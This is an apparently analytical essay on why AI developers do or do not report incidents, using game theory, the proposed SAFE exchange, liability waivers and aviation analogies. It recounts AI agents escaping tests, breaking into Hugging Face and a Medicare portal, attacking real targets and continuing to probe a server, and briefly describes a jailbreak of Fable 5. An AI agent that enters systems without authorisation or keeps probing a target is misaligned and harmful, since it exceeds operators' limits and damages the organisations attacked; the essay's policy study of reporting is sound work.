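These results assume that an outside body sets how much each firm shares and can enforce it. If the firms choose for themselves, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, because when one firm shares more, the other spends less on its own security and then has less to offer in return. The model leaves out the cost of writing a report, bad publicity and any gain from a rival's breach, so none of these explains the result. An AI developer could face the same problem if it told rivals how its agents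 had escaped from a test and they responded by doing less testing of their own.

Gordon and colleagues had little data on actual behaviour. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified a sharing centre. As a remedy, they suggest charging each member for the other members' losses, less a fixed subsidy, so that each firm has a reason to reduce everyone's losses. The centre would have to measure those losses accurately, which would be hard for a stolen customer database and harder for an event like the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

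Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two competing firms sell similar products, and customers buy more when they know the firms are cooperating on security. Sharing adds to a firm's own security spending instead of replacing it. If one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more. Larger firms share more because they have more sales to gain. Firms whose products are close substitutes also share more, because sharing softens the price competition between them.

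Firms in this model still don't share everything, because they would lose customers if the shared information leaked. If sharing reduces demand for the industry's products instead of raising it, they share nothing.

Which result applies to AI depends largely on how customers react. A bank choosing a coding agent might be reassured that the developer exchanges reports with its rivals. It might also read that the developer's agent had broken into a government server and buy from someone else. A confidential exchange seems more likely to reassure customers, since they see who the members are but not the incidents. But they can't see whether a member ever reports anything either, so a company could get much of the benefit by joining without reporting.

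### A game with five developers

A numerical example shows when reporting can continue without a law requiring it. Suppose five developers each have one incident in every round. Reporting an incident lowers the reporting developer's payoff by 4 and raises each other developer's payoff by 2.

A developer therefore loses 4 by reporting, while the other four gain a total of 8. If all five report, each gains 8 from the others' reports and loses 4 by making its own, for a net gain of 4. If nobody reports, each ends with 0. But whatever the others do, a developer is better off by 4 if it doesn't report its own incident, so in a game that lasts a single round nobody reports, although all five would gain if everyone did.

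Now suppose that the game has no fixed end and the developers agree on a rule. They all report in every round, but if a concealed incident comes to light, all sharing stops for good. Two numbers determine whether a developer will keep to the rule:

- q is the chance that the others discover a concealed incident before the next round.
- δ, the discount factor, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 8 now.

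A developer that reports in every round, alongside the others, earns 4 each time. The value today of that whole stream is

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

Concealing one incident saves the developer 4 immediately. With probability q, it also loses all the sharing from the next round onwards, which is worth δ × 4/(1 − δ) today. Reporting is therefore at least as good as concealing if

4 ≤ q × δ × 4/(1 − δ).

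Dividing both sides by 4 and multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 1 − δ ≤ qδ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

A plan to conceal incidents in many rounds doesn't change the condition, because the developer faces the same choice each time.

| Chance that others discover a concealed incident (q) | Lowest discount factor at which reporting holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 |

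How easily a developer meets these thresholds depends on how much it values future rounds. If a round lasts three months and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, its discount factor is about 0.976, and a 2.5% chance of discovery is enough. But the discount factor must also reflect the chance that the arrangement will still exist and matter next round. A developer that expects the coming year to decide who leads the industry may put little value on warnings it would receive after that.

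The example also assumes that all developers have the same number of incidents. Suppose one of them has three per round and the other four have one each. If it reports all three, it loses 12 and gains only 8 from the others' reports. That is a net loss of 4 in every round, so it would not stay in the arrangement however patient it was. The other four would each have a net gain of 8 per round. The developer whose reports would help the others most therefore has the strongest reason to stay out.

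Another assumption is that every developer knows about its own incidents, but in the Medicare case OpenAI at first did not. Outsiders cannot always tell a company that has not found an incident from one that is hiding it. A rule that ends all sharing the first time an unreported incident is discovered could therefore end the arrangement over an honest failure.

The threat also has to be believable. After a discovery, all five developers would do better to forgive the offender and start again, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from concealing an incident. Silence can also persist in the repeated game, because no developer gains by being the first to report if it expects the others to say nothing. The calculation shows that reporting can last once it has begun, but gives no reason to expect it to begin.

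### Closed clubs and private benefits

The third premise fails if the reports stay inside a closed group, because members can exclude any company that doesn't contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among six developers created one such group.

Excluding a single company is a more precise penalty than ending all sharing. In the five-developer game, an expelled member loses as much as it would if all sharing ended, so the condition for keeping it honest is the same. But the four who remain are worse off, because each now receives 6 from the others and loses 4 by reporting, for a net gain of only 2 a round. With q at 0.25, they need a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.8 to keep reporting. If they expel a second member, the remaining three each receive 4 and lose 4, so they gain nothing from sharing.

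Few companies develop frontier models, so a club for sharing incident reports has few members and can hardly enforce its rules by expelling one. Expulsion also reduces safety, because the expelled developer keeps running its models without the warnings that might prevent its next incident.

Another objection is that reporting may directly benefit the reporter enough to change the result, though the second premise already allows for some benefit. If a developer loses 4 by reporting but recovers 3, it still stays silent in a single round. In repeated play with q at 0.25, however, reporting can be sustained at a discount factor as low as 0.36.

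A developer that hands over its records of an incident might get a diagnosis that its own staff had missed. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares the software that surrounds an AI agent and monitors everything it does to an aircraft's flight recorder. He argued in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) that if security experts can study the software's records after an accident, they can work out better controls for the industry.

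A developer can also gain trust by reporting. Gal-Or and Ghose suggest that a firm shows its customers it takes security seriously when it reports a breach to a body like CERT. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) gives trust as the software company's main reason for joining an AI security alliance in October 2026. GitLab promised to share practical work by its AI and security teams but did not mention sharing reports of its own incidents.

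Companies that take part may also influence the standards and laws that later bind them. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, linked the same alliance to discussions of AI regulation in Washington, saying Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this conversation" (Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026)).

Getting help is the only one of these benefits that clearly depends on sending in reports. A company gains influence by sitting on the committee that drafts the rules, and customers may trust it more just because it is a member. Influence and trust are good reasons to join a sharing arrangement, but weaker reasons to tell the other members about an embarrassing incident.

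### Silence as a sign of guilt

A different objection is that silence can also hurt a developer. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, showed how customers can draw conclusions from what a seller leaves out. If a seller could prove that its product was good but doesn't, buyers will assume the worst.

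Suppose customers know that five developers have had incidents of severity 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but not which developer had which. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average severity, 3, for each. The developer with severity 1 can improve its reputation by publishing its report. The average among the other four is then 3.5, so the developers with severities 2 and 3 publish as well. The average for the remaining two is 4.5, so the one with severity 4 publishes, and customers can work out that the last had the worst incident. They then know the severity of every developer's incident, even though no one was required to report.

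This happens only if customers know there is something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If outsiders can't tell whether a company has any information, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

The same numbers illustrate his point. Suppose customers think there is a 20% chance that a developer has had an incident, with all five severities equally likely. The average severity of an incident is 3, so the expected severity for a silent developer is 20% of 3, or 0.6. Even a developer with the mildest incident, severity 1, looks better if it says nothing, so nobody publishes. If customers put the chance at 50%, a developer with a severity 1 incident publishes, but any developer with a worse incident still does better by staying silent.

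Dye's version fits the Medicare case. Between June and September 2026, outsiders had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had been inside the portal, so they could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence, and it did not harm the company's reputation. The harm came later, when people learned how long the company had known.

Expectations changed that summer, however. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). One explanation is that OpenAI's disclosure made silence from its closest rival look suspicious. Anthropic may also have checked its own records after reading about the break-in.

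A frontier developer that reports no incidents now appears either not to be looking for them or to be withholding them. This gives it a reason to publish something, but little reason to publish its worst incident, because outsiders still don't know which incidents occurred. Customers who compare totals may also penalise a developer for searching thoroughly. OpenAI's list of incidents is long partly because it searched so hard, and a rival that searched less could have a much shorter list and a better reputation.

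### The SAFE proposal

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The alliance began with about two dozen members and passed 120 within about a week. On 4 August it published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, through which companies would report incidents involving AI agents. Staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the plan.

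SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential system for learning from mistakes. Members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. A company would have to report even if it had believed the target was a simulation. This rule would cover the test failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

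| Step | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first, confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, when appropriate |
| Give an update on fixes | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour limit, and Axios reports the other deadlines. These deadlines are much shorter than the time OpenAI took in the Medicare case. Its security team had the intrusion on record by 12 August. If OpenAI had belonged to a working SAFE and counted from that date, its confidential report would have been due on 18 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

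The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ways to reduce the drawbacks of reporting. SAFE would collect reports confidentially and focus on learning rather than "blame or enforcement". The foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, also said that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. Governments could take part only as observers.

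But SAFE has no safe harbour, a legal promise to spare a reporting company some penalty or liability. Members would have to preserve prompts, logs, credentials and a record of the agent's actions, all of which a claimant's lawyer would want to see. The duty to publish within 30 days also limits the value of confidentiality, although it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", an exception that a cautious legal department could use often.

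The lack of enforcement may encourage candid reports, but a member that conceals an incident faces little penalty from SAFE itself. In the five-developer game, developers keep reporting only because there are consequences if a concealed incident is discovered.

SAFE would share the original reports only with its members. It would also turn repeated failures into recommendations, tests and detection rules, and publish these where appropriate. Any company could then use them, even without joining. This is good for safety, but it removes one of the main reasons for a reluctant developer to join.

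Several of the most important developers have not joined the alliance. In October 2026 its members included Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, Tech.eu reported. Amazon had joined in August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Microsoft and Amazon were therefore the only two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members in the alliance.

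The public-good argument is one explanation. Many of the alliance's members, such as Visa and BlackRock, mainly use AI agents or sell products to protect against them. They could learn a great deal from the failures of frontier models and may have fewer failures of their own to report. A company like OpenAI is closer to the developer with three incidents a round.

The four absent companies may also have stayed out because they already have the Forum as a channel, or because the alliance was Nvidia's project and promotes open models, which Nvidia also makes. The second reason can't fully explain their absence, since OpenAI and Google signed the open letter in support of open-source AI that led to the alliance. When asked why OpenAI was missing, Weatherford said only that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants.

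The same companies have been willing to share other kinds of information. In June 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined Akrites, a project to find, fix and disclose flaws in widely used open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). A developer that reports a flaw in someone else's code can take credit for finding it. The companies' participation suggests that frontier developers object less to sharing information in general than to reporting what their own agents did wrong.

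Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. His account is weak evidence of companies' willingness to share, because those with serious objections can decline to join the alliance. The alliance's growth is also a poor measure of how much its members will report, since joining does not yet oblige them to disclose incidents.

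On 2 September the alliance came under the Linux Foundation's governance, which should reassure companies that were reluctant to report their failures to a body run by Nvidia. SAFE was still a proposal, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it that month as an open request for comments. When an interviewer in Prague suggested in October that members might not share with their rivals, Weatherford conceded that some would always ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

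### Which companies publish threat reports

Some developers publish information about risks without belonging to any exchange. The American Security Project, a US think tank, examined 30 leading AI companies in the United States and China. Roughly 80% of the US companies published information on new or emerging risks, while none of the 15 largest Chinese companies by market value published an equivalent report, according to its *ASP AI Imperative 2030 Report Reveals Divide Between US and China*. Courtney Manning, who directs the project's AI work, said some of the Chinese companies issued "flimsy" reports that identified no risks and others ignored the subject.

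The US figure is weaker evidence against the public-good argument than it looks. No general law required these companies to publish, but a threat report typically describes how criminals or foreign agents misused a company's model and how the company stopped them. Publishing that can be good publicity, and it harms the company far less than admitting that its own agent broke into a server. A company can publish threat reports regularly and still keep such an incident to itself.

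Customers may take a developer's silence as a sign of guilt, which may explain part of the gap in reporting between the US and China. When most large US developers publish reports, customers notice one that doesn't. In China, if none of the largest companies publishes a proper report, no company stands out by staying silent.

The survey also counts only what companies tell the public. A Chinese company that publishes nothing may still be reporting illegal content to the government, as the 2023 rules require. The researchers chose the Chinese companies by market value, so their sample could miss privately owned developers with some of the country's most capable models.

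## Liability, penalties and offers of protection

In the game with five developers, reporting an incident reduced a developer's payoff by a fixed amount. In practice, how much reporting harms a developer depends largely on what regulators, courts and the public do with the report. A government can reduce that harm by promising leniency, or make concealment riskier by punishing it. In October 2026 the US government threatened developers that failed to report, and by mid-November it was asking its agencies to be lenient.

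### What a developer may fear

A developer that reports an incident may face a fine, a private lawsuit, an order to withdraw the model, or bad publicity. A promise of protection from one of these usually doesn't cover the others.

California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are for breaking each law, including its reporting rules, so an honest report of an accident doesn't trigger them by itself. But the report may show that the developer broke another rule, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework.

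Private lawsuits are harder to predict. A claimant suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In the United States, claimants can demand internal documents before trial. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they are also what a claimant or prosecutor needs.

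The better a company investigates, the more such documents it creates. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent crosses the limits its operator set. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report.

Companies that suffer data breaches already face the risk that their own investigations will be used against them in court. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give its customers' lawyers a consultant's report on a breach the year before. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to such breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down or told them not to write a report at all. Fear of a lawsuit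 can therefore stop a company from learning from its own incident, as well as from telling others about it.

No law can waive bad publicity, although a confidential channel may avoid some of it. Reporting late makes it worse. In both the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, much of the criticism was about the delay. A developer deciding whether to report should therefore compare the publicity from reporting now with the publicity if someone else found the incident later. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story published by CNA, noted that AI companies had disclosed some break-outs by their agents only after independent researchers discovered them.

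### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An order to withdraw a model can cost a developer far more than a fine. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer to be sure of complying with a US export control directive. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5.21 pm that day and required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

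The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them too, without a jailbreak.

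Anthropic obeyed the directive but argued against it:

1. No developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.
2. Every model on the market is therefore open to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock some information in particular circumstances.
3. If one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, developers can hardly release any new frontier models.

The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

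The argument is sound if the government's evidence was what Anthropic believed it to be. Anthropic relied on what officials had told it and on a report it thought was the basis of the directive. The officials may have known more than they disclosed, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access.

Anthropic believed that someone had shared the jailbreak with officials and did not describe itself as the source, so the June suspension is not a case of a government punishing a developer for its own report. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards, but this cooperation did not prevent the order.

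A developer could conclude from this that it should tell officials as little as possible, because they may shut down a product within hours of seeing evidence of a weakness. Or it might decide to tell them first, because the evidence could reach them anyway and the developer would want to explain it.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. A promise to waive fines would not have helped Anthropic, which had to withdraw a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. To reassure a developer about withdrawal orders, a government would have to say in advance what kind of evidence leads to one and give the developer a chance to respond.

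### When it pays to report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard theory of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They asked how a government can persuade offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence.

Suppose the fine for an incident is 60 and the government discovers 20% of the incidents that companies conceal. A company that conceals an incident pays 20% of 60, or 12, on average. If the government fines companies slightly less than 12 when they report an incident, they pay less on average by reporting. They have almost as much reason as before to prevent incidents, because an incident still costs them about 12. The government also saves money, since it doesn't have to track down the companies that report. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a small, certain amount instead of risking a large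 one.

This works because the government controls the whole penalty. With AI incidents, it often doesn't. Suppose exposure costs a developer 60 in fines and another 40 in damages to the people harmed. The chance of exposure is still 20%, so the average cost of silence is

0.2 × (60 + 40) = 20.

The government now offers to waive the fine for any developer that reports. Victims learn from the report whom to sue, so the developer still pays the damages of 40. Even with the fine waived, reporting costs the developer twice as much as staying silent.

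For a fine of F, damages of D and a chance of exposure p, waiving the fine is enough only if

p × (F + D) ≥ D, which means p ≥ D/(F + D).

With these numbers, p must be at least 40/100, or 40%. If the damages were 140 instead of 40, p would have to be at least 70%. Waiving fines is therefore least effective for the incidents that do the most harm to other people.

The government can change the offer in several ways.

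| Offer to a developer that reports | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 |
| No fine | 40 | 20 |
| No fine, and a fine of 160 for concealed incidents | 40 | 40 |
| No fine, and the report stays confidential and out of court | 8 | 20 |
| No fine and no damages | 0 | 20 |

In the fourth row, the developer pays damages only if the victims find out some other way, and the chance of that is 20%. Confidentiality makes reporting worthwhile here without removing anyone's right to sue, but only because the victims aren't told. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was the party that most needed to hear from OpenAI, because it had a vulnerability in its server to fix. A developer can report confidentially to a regulator, but it can't warn the affected organisation without revealing that the organisation has grounds for a claim.

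The higher fine in the third row has a different drawback. It is fair only for developers that knew about an incident and hid it, so a developer that never looks for incidents avoids it, and its average cost stays at 20. If it looks, finds one and reports it, it pays 40. Jennifer Arlen described a similar effect in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994): a company may police its employees less if what it finds increases its own liability. Searching on OpenAI's scale is also expensive, and a penalty for concealment alone would give a less careful rival another reason not to start. So the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

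The possibility of a withdrawal order makes reporting even less attractive. Suppose such an order would cost 300, and there is a 10% chance of one whenever the government learns of an incident. That raises the cost of reporting by 30, to 70 with the fine waived, but raises the cost of silence by only 6, to 26. The chance of exposure would now have to exceed about 54% for reporting to cost less than silence.

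All these figures are invented, and the chance of exposure is the hardest to estimate. The Medicare breach suggests that it is very low for an agent that leaves no visible damage. Employees, journalists and outside researchers raise the chance of exposure. The model leaves out any benefit the developer gets from reporting, such as help with the diagnosis, and any extra anger at a cover-up. Both would make reporting more attractive.

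### The US offer of November 2026

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force demanded disclosure, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took steps towards legal action against AI companies over unsafe products. On 12 November the task force changed its approach and recommended that federal agencies limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report relaying Bloomberg. An unnamed official said that the agencies' standards for taking action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

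Other reports describe different beneficiaries. CNA reported that the task force had discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fearing legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reported that the task force was encouraging regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Geller quoted the task force's reasoning that "the cybersecurity risk environment has changed" for organisations that recently had reasonable protections.

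Hugging Face's defences failed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. If the relief is for victims of attacks, Hugging Face would benefit but OpenAI would not. If it is for AI companies that report incidents, OpenAI could benefit as well.

Protecting victims from penalties could still lead developers to report more. A bank that doesn't fear its regulator is more likely to report a break-in by an AI agent, and investigators may then trace the agent to its developer. In the example above, if this raised the developer's chance of exposure from 20% to 45%, silence would cost it 45 on average, compared with 40 for reporting with its fine waived. The developer would still need its own waiver, because reporting without one would cost 100.

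The recommendation covers only part of what a developer may fear, because it asks only federal agencies to hold back. None of the accounts mentions private or foreign claims, and a request to federal agencies could not block them. A hospital could still sue a developer whose agent had disrupted its systems, a state attorney general could enforce state law, and Australia could prosecute a company under Australian law. In the model, the offer removes some or all of the fine of 60 and leaves the damages of 40.

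The recommendation is also weaker than a safe harbour because it is not binding. An agency can reject advice from the White House, or follow it and later change its mind. US agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that reported in month six could face action in month eighteen unless the agency had agreed in writing not to penalise it. A cautious lawyer would want to see that agreement before advising a client to report.

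After the meeting, the task force did not say whether new rules would follow, and the administration had not announced mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, opposes a related proposal, a Senate bill that would limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. He wrote in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published the day after the task force met, that the bill "could make a bad problem a whole lot worse". Butler and the task force agree that AI now finds weaknesses in computer systems very quickly. The task force concludes that a company may fall victim despite reasonable precautions, but Butler argues that this is the wrong time to weaken companies' reasons to take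 them.

Courts judge reasonable care by what a company could have known and done at the time, so a company whose safeguards fail against an entirely new kind of attack may already have a good defence. A blanket promise of leniency would therefore mostly help companies that had ignored known weaknesses. But a good defence is expensive to prove, and the prospect of an investigation may be enough to stop even a careful company from reporting an incident.

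### A US law that protects sharing

The United States has already tried offering legal immunity to companies that share security information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their systems for threats and share what they find with one another or the government. Its main protection, recorded in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2024), bars lawsuits in US courts against companies for monitoring or sharing in the way the act allows. Federal and state regulators also may not use the shared information to punish a company's lawful activities.

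The immunity covers sharing information about a breach but not the breach itself, so customers can still sue a company that failed to protect their data. In the model, the act prevents sharing from creating new liability but doesn't reduce the original damages of 40.

The act would also protect only part of a report on an AI incident. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a security hole or of a method for getting past a defence. OpenAI's description of the hole in the Medicare server would probably qualify. An explanation of the company's training methods, and of why the model kept looking for a way in, probably would not. The act also does not protect sharing with foreign powers, a term that includes foreign governments and their agencies, so it would not have covered OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

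Immunity did not ensure that companies took part. The Department of Homeland Security runs an exchange under the act, called Automated Indicator Sharing, through which computers share technical details of threats. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants also fell.

Officials attributed the fall in volume largely to one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. That agency had no need of immunity from lawsuits, so the figures do not show that immunity is useless. An earlier review by the inspector general found that the indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. The exchange shows that companies need a reason to share as well as protection. An AI exchange that collected notices without any account of what the agent did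 or why could lose its members in the same way.

The law's future is uncertain. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse. In September 2026 Congress extended the law to 11 December as part of a stopgap funding bill. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

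Congress returned from its Thanksgiving recess without agreeing how to fund the government after 11 December, although another stopgap looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Such a bill could extend the 2015 law again. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told The IT Nerd that short renewals hinder the free flow of threat information. A company's lawyers can't easily approve a long-term sharing programme when its legal protection may end within weeks.

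### Pilots, railroads and data breaches

The best-known success is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the model for the SAFE proposal. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million.

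NASA removes the names before it shares a report. It also gives the pilot a dated receipt, which the pilot can show if the FAA later discovers the violation from another source. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot meets several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident.
- It did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
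- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

ASRS therefore offers much less protection than a general amnesty. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would not have met the last condition, because it reported the intrusion about four weeks after its security team recorded it.

NASA also runs a confidential system, funded by the Federal Railroad Administration, for reporting near misses on US railways. By one count, only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined. The system may cover a larger share of workers than of railroads, because most of the 800 are small local lines and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, is a member. Even so, participation contrasts sharply with that in aviation, where NASA also collects the reports.

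In aviation, the regulator promised leniency, and any pilot could take advantage of it. Railroad workers mainly fear their employer, so the rail system covers only railroads that sign an agreement with the regulator and the unions not to discipline workers who report. Large freight railroads wanted to keep the right to discipline workers in some of those cases.

AI developers are in a similar position to the railroads. An engineer who finds an intrusion in the logs may want to report it, but the company decides whether to tell anyone outside. A system that accepted reports directly from engineers and protected them from being fired would come closer to ASRS. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but most incidents are far less serious.

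Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to report, since the next crash could kill them. Other people can often see a pilot's mistake on radar or from another cockpit, so it is more likely to be exposed than an AI agent entering and leaving a server unnoticed. The two million reports are good evidence that people report their mistakes when they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence of what a company would do.

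Data breach laws take the opposite approach to ASRS by compelling companies to report and offering little in return. Kesari (2023) found that consumer complaints fell after US states closed the loophole for stolen encryption keys. This suggests that widening a duty to report can reduce harm without any offer of immunity, although the states that tightened their laws may have differed from the rest in other ways. Victims of a data breach also tend to notice when a thief uses their bank details, so hiding a breach is riskier than hiding many AI incidents.

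### Does protection shelter negligence?

The main objection to immunity is that it protects careless companies at their victims' expense. Developers take precautions partly because accidents cost them money. If reporting an accident removes that cost, they have less reason to prevent it, and the people harmed lose their compensation without having agreed to give it up.

In the earlier example, an incident costs a silent developer 20 on average. Suppose a safeguard that costs 3 would reduce the chance of an incident from 30% to 10%. It would save the developer 20% of 20, or 4, so it is worth buying. If reporting brings full immunity, a developer that reports pays nothing for an incident, and the safeguard is no longer worth buying. There would be more reports and more incidents. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme avoids this by charging a company that reports about as much as it would expect to pay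 if it stayed silent, but a full waiver removes that incentive to prevent incidents.

A government can instead protect the report and leave the company responsible for its conduct. US law does this for transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and nobody may use its accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The victims' families can still sue the airline and use the facts that investigators gathered, but they have to prove negligence without the board's conclusions.

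A 2005 US law gives hospitals similar protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a specialist safety organisation, and the patient's lawyers generally can't obtain that analysis. They can still obtain the patient's medical record, even if the hospital sent the organisation a copy.

A law could keep an AI developer's analysis of an incident out of court while leaving the original logs available to claimants. Engineers could then write frankly about what they should have done differently. Developers would have less reason to tell investigators to write nothing down, as some companies do.

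But this compromise works only if victims know that they have a claim. If the report is protected and the owner of a server doesn't know that an AI agent has been inside it, the owner has no reason to use the right to sue. The developer would therefore also have to notify anyone its agent had affected, which would again expose it to the damages of 40 and give it a reason to stay silent. It is then hard to avoid penalizing developers that fail to notify, whatever protection the law gives to the report.

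Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 limits how the government may use information that an organisation gives the National Cyber Security Coordinator after a cyberattack. Regulators generally can't use that information against the organisation, but they can investigate the same event with their own powers. The government has also established a Cyber Incident Review Board to review serious incidents without assigning blame. According to Lawfare, the board's approach to liability is likely to limit its impact.

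Parliament wrote the 2024 law with the victims of attacks in mind. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was the victim and OpenAI ran the agent that broke in, so the law would not clearly have protected OpenAI's account of what its model had done. The bill that the Australian government plans for 2027 could extend the same limited protection to developers, alongside its penalties for late notification.

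## Trade secrets and competition law

Even a developer that faced no fine or lawsuit might hesitate to share a full incident report, because the report could reveal how its models work. If the recipients are rivals, competition law may also limit what the companies can tell one another.

### What the law protects

Incident reports rarely threaten patents or copyright. To get a patent, an inventor has to publish how the invention works, so a report can't give away what a granted patent covers. It could, however, spoil a later application by making the invention public first. Copyright covers the wording of code and documents but not the ideas in them, so it doesn't stop a rival from using a method it learns from a report.

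Trade secrets are much more exposed. EU and US law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's trade secrets may include model weights, training methods and plans for unreleased products. The owner can sue someone who steals or leaks a secret, but not someone who works it out independently.

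Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its legal protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a company also loses its rights if it discloses a secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A developer's lawyers will therefore want a confidentiality agreement, or a law with the same effect, before the developer shares a detailed incident report.

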